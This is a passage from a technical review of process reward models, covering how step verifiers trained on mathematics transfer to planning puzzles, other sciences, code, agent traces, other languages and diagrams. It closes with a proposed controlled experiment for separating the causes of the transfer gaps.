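Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, avoided noisy labels by generating puzzles that a program can solve, such as restacking blocks or moving cars by ferry. They wrote the puzzles in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and used templates to turn each action into an English reasoning step. The program scores an action 0 if it is impossible, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if it must later be undone, 0.75 if it is valid but not part of a shortest plan, and 1 if it is part of one. The dataset has about 985,000 steps.

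The pair trained some verifiers on mathematics labels alone and others on an equal mixture of mathematics and planning labels. They tested both kinds on MR-Ben, where the task is to find the first error in solutions from several subjects. Each cell shows F1 without the planning data, then with it.

| Mathematics labels, backbone | Mathematics | Biology | Physics | Medicine | Chemistry | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
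| PRM800K, Qwen2.5-Math | 47.5 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 27.1 | 40.0 → 45.0 | 23.9 → 30.0 | 29.7 → 37.6 | 22.4 → 27.6 |
| PRM800K, Llama 3.1 | 39.3 → 44.4 | 25.0 → 36.6 | 30.7 → 42.1 | 24.0 → 35.5 | 27.3 → 36.4 | 22.4 → 28.1 |
| Math-Shepherd, Qwen2.5-Math | 25.8 → 43.2 | 2.8 → 13.3 | 8.3 → 33.6 | 2.1 → 9.0 | 9.4 → 20.6 | 0.6 → 15.6 |

Block puzzles improve error detection in medicine, which is surprising because the puzzles contain no medical facts. Pisano and Navigli suggest that checking whether an action is allowed teaches a verifier to check whether a reasoning step is justified.

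A simpler explanation is that the verifier became stricter. In medicine, the Llama verifier found 24.9% of the first errors, up from 14.0%, but passed only 61.9% of the correct solutions, down from 84.4%. When a verifier accepts nearly everything, rejecting more will often raise its F1 even if it is no better at telling good steps from bad. Comparing the verifiers at several thresholds would show how much of the gain comes from better discrimination. The mixtures also had twice as much training data.

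The gain was smaller in another group's test. After Pisano and Navigli fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on planning data, its average on LSR-Ben rose from 26.5 to 28.8. The model gained 7.5 points in computer science but only 0.8 in biology.

Planning data also has to be combined with mathematics data. A verifier trained on planning data alone averaged 18.4 on ProcessBench. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar score for another kind of artificial reasoning data, with 20,000 examples raising the ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2.

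### From mathematics to code and agents

Verifiers trained on mathematics transfer best to code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one verifier on mathematics and another on programming problems. Both started from Qwen2.5-72B and had 400,000 examples. The table shows average percentage accuracy over four code benchmarks.

| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Mathematics verifier | Code verifier |
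|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics verifier averages 0.9 points higher than the one trained on code, so there is no sign of a transfer gap. However, the code verifier may be a weak baseline. Chen and Wang's group kept mathematics labels only where several models agreed on the location of the error, but describes no such filter for code. The backbone was also pretrained on a lot of code, which probably supplied most of the knowledge needed to judge these solutions.

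A mathematics-trained verifier can also find errors in the work of AI agents. Agent Error Bench covers household tasks in a text game, online shopping and general research questions. The 14-billion-parameter version of *GPRM* found the earliest error in 54% of cases, compared with 45% for AgentDebug, a debugging method that uses GPT-4.1. The comparison included no verifier trained on agent errors, so the transfer gap is unknown. GPRM's use of later steps may also have helped.

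### Why the raw losses are not comparable

A loss of 10 points means different things on different tests, because the score from guessing differs. A verifier that guesses gets 50% when ranking pairs of true and false statements. In best-of-N, it gets the candidates' average accuracy, which depends on the generator. On first-error F1, a verifier that flags steps at random scores at most about 15 on 7-step solutions and 9 on 14-step ones, if the error is equally likely to be at any step.

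The baselines differ as well. The table therefore describes the separate results and shouldn't be read as a ranking.

| Transfer from English mathematics text | Test | Baseline | Loss (points) | Recovered by training on the new kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Swahili word problems | Best-of-64, MGSM | Verifier trained on Swahili | 8.8 to 13.6 | 68% to 85%, with seven languages |
| To German, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese | Best-of-64, MGSM | Verifier trained on each language | None on average | Nothing to recover |
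| To diagrams | None published for a text-only verifier | – | Unknown | Unknown |
| To nine subjects far from mathematics | Weighted vote of 16, MMLU-Pro | VersaPRM | 2.5 (3.5 in mathematics) | All, because VersaPRM is the baseline |
| To code | Best-of-8, four benchmarks | Verifier trained on code | None on average | Nothing to recover |

The closest result for diagrams comes from the paired test by Gui and colleagues, which compares calculation steps with steps about visual relations. VisualPRM ranked 31 more calculation pairs correctly than relation pairs, and training on program-checked scenes cut the difference to 15. VisualPRM had already been trained on images, so a text-only verifier would probably do worse on the relation pairs.

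### Are the gaps alike?

One view is that all these losses have the same cause. A verifier will judge Swahili, diagrams or biology badly if its backbone is weak in them, and some training on the new input will help. The results for separate subjects support the link to the backbone. With the same PRM800K and planning labels, Pisano and Navigli's Llama verifier scores 9 points below their Qwen2.5-Math verifier in mathematics, but 10 points above it in biology and 6 in medicine. The Swahili result is also consistent with this link, since Wang and colleagues' backbone was built for English and Chinese, but they didn't repeat the comparison with a backbone that is better at Swahili.

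The second part is true, but it is weak evidence about what caused the errors. Target data helped with Swahili, visual relations and most subjects. Ong and colleagues' perception labels also helped, although their training data had puzzles and charts instead of advanced mathematics. Almost any model improves when trained on the kind of input it will be tested on, whatever the cause of its earlier errors.

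The opposing view is that the verifier lacks something different in each case. A translated step has the same content as the original, so the verifier only has to handle the new language. A diagram adds evidence that isn't in the text. A new subject requires facts that may be in neither the question nor the solution. If so, each transfer should produce different errors and need a different remedy.

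The type of error is the best evidence for this so far. VisualPRM is weak mostly on statements about the image. In new subjects, verifiers fall furthest behind general models on knowledge errors and on steps that contradict the question, but they also do badly on miscalculations. The subject gap therefore seems to come from both missing facts and unfamiliar solutions. No comparable breakdown exists for languages, though the Swahili loss on word problems suggests a problem with comprehension.

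Extended reasoning provides another test of the missing-facts account, because a model can work out a calculation by thinking longer but usually can't work out a fact it never learned. Sun and colleagues ran four Qwen3 models with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised F1 by an average of 13 points in both physics and chemistry but only 3 in biology, where knowledge errors are most common. This is what the missing-facts account predicts, though some of the difference may be chance, since each subject has only about 400 solutions.

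The most direct test of these accounts would be to supply what the model lacks. If the accounts are right, translating the Swahili, describing the diagram or stating the relevant biological fact should restore performance. The available results are incomplete. Extracted visual facts helped EVPV-PRM, but it received the image whether or not it was given those facts. For the subject gap, Zeng and colleagues removed both the correct answer and the detailed definitions from their labelling prompt. Agreement with the human check then fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions that the labeller had originally passed. This suggests that having the answer makes up for a lot of missing knowledge, but the sample was only 30 solutions and removing the definitions may also have contributed to the fall.

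Current evidence suggests that the three gaps have both shared and separate causes. Weak backbones probably contribute to all three, but improving a backbone's Swahili wouldn't help it interpret diagrams, and better step labels alone won't add much to its knowledge of biology. VersaPRM, trained on 14 subjects, still missed 70% of the knowledge errors in LSR-Ben, almost as many as the much larger Qwen mathematics verifier (73%).

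### A controlled comparison

A fair test would change one thing at a time and use the same measure throughout. It could start with the triangle problem from earlier sections, whose solution involves reading a relation from the diagram (side y is adjacent to the angle), recalling a fact (the cosine gives the adjacent side) and doing a calculation (20 cos 60° = 10). Researchers would write a false version of each step and check whether the verifier gives the true version a higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in every condition, and no threshold would be needed.

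Each problem would appear in English, German and Swahili, with two versions in each language: one with the diagram and one with a complete text description of it. The solution steps and errors would stay the same, so any change in accuracy would come from the language or from the use of a diagram or text.

Changing the subject changes the content, but the structure can be matched. In physics, a 20-newton force acting at 60° to the floor has a horizontal component of 20 cos 60° = 10 newtons. The relation and the calculation are the same as for the triangle, and the fact could be that only the horizontal component does work on an object sliding along the floor. In biology, a family tree could show that each parent carries one copy of a recessive gene. The fact is that a child needs two copies to have the condition, and the calculation is ½ × ½ = ¼.

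To compare the benefits of target data across the three gaps, researchers should train all the verifiers from one vision-language backbone. The first would train only on English mathematics text. Each of the others would add the same number of labels from a new language, from diagrams or from a new subject. Before this training, researchers should test whether the backbone can translate the sentences, describe the diagrams and answer questions about the facts.

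They would then supply the missing part by adding an English translation, a description of the diagram or a statement of the fact. If A₀ is accuracy on English mathematics text, A₁ is accuracy in the new condition and A₂ is accuracy after the addition, the share of the loss recovered is

$$R=\frac{A_2-A_1}{A_0-A_1}$$

If accuracy falls from 95% to 64% with a diagram and rises to 88% with a description, R is 24/31, or 77%. When the loss is only a few points, R is too unstable to be useful.

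If weak backbones explain all three gaps, errors should concentrate on items the backbone failed before training, whether the difficulty was Swahili, a diagram or biology. If the verifier lacks something different in each case, adding a description should mainly fix errors about relations, and adding a stated fact should mainly fix factual errors. Translation should help with all three kinds of error. If none of these additions helps much, the cause is more likely to be unfamiliar style or poor training labels.

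With 300 pairs per condition for each kind of error, the difference between accuracies of 90% and 80% would have a standard error of about 3 points. Three subjects, three languages, two forms and three kinds of error would require 32,400 scores per verifier before any of the additions. Most of the work would be writing and translating 900 problems, though templates could reduce it.

The subject comparison would remain the least certain, because biology statements might be harder to judge than geometry statements. Testing general models on the same pairs would help, as it does for LSR-Ben. If the general models lost as much accuracy in biology as the mathematics verifier did, the cause would probably be harder problems, not the verifier's training.
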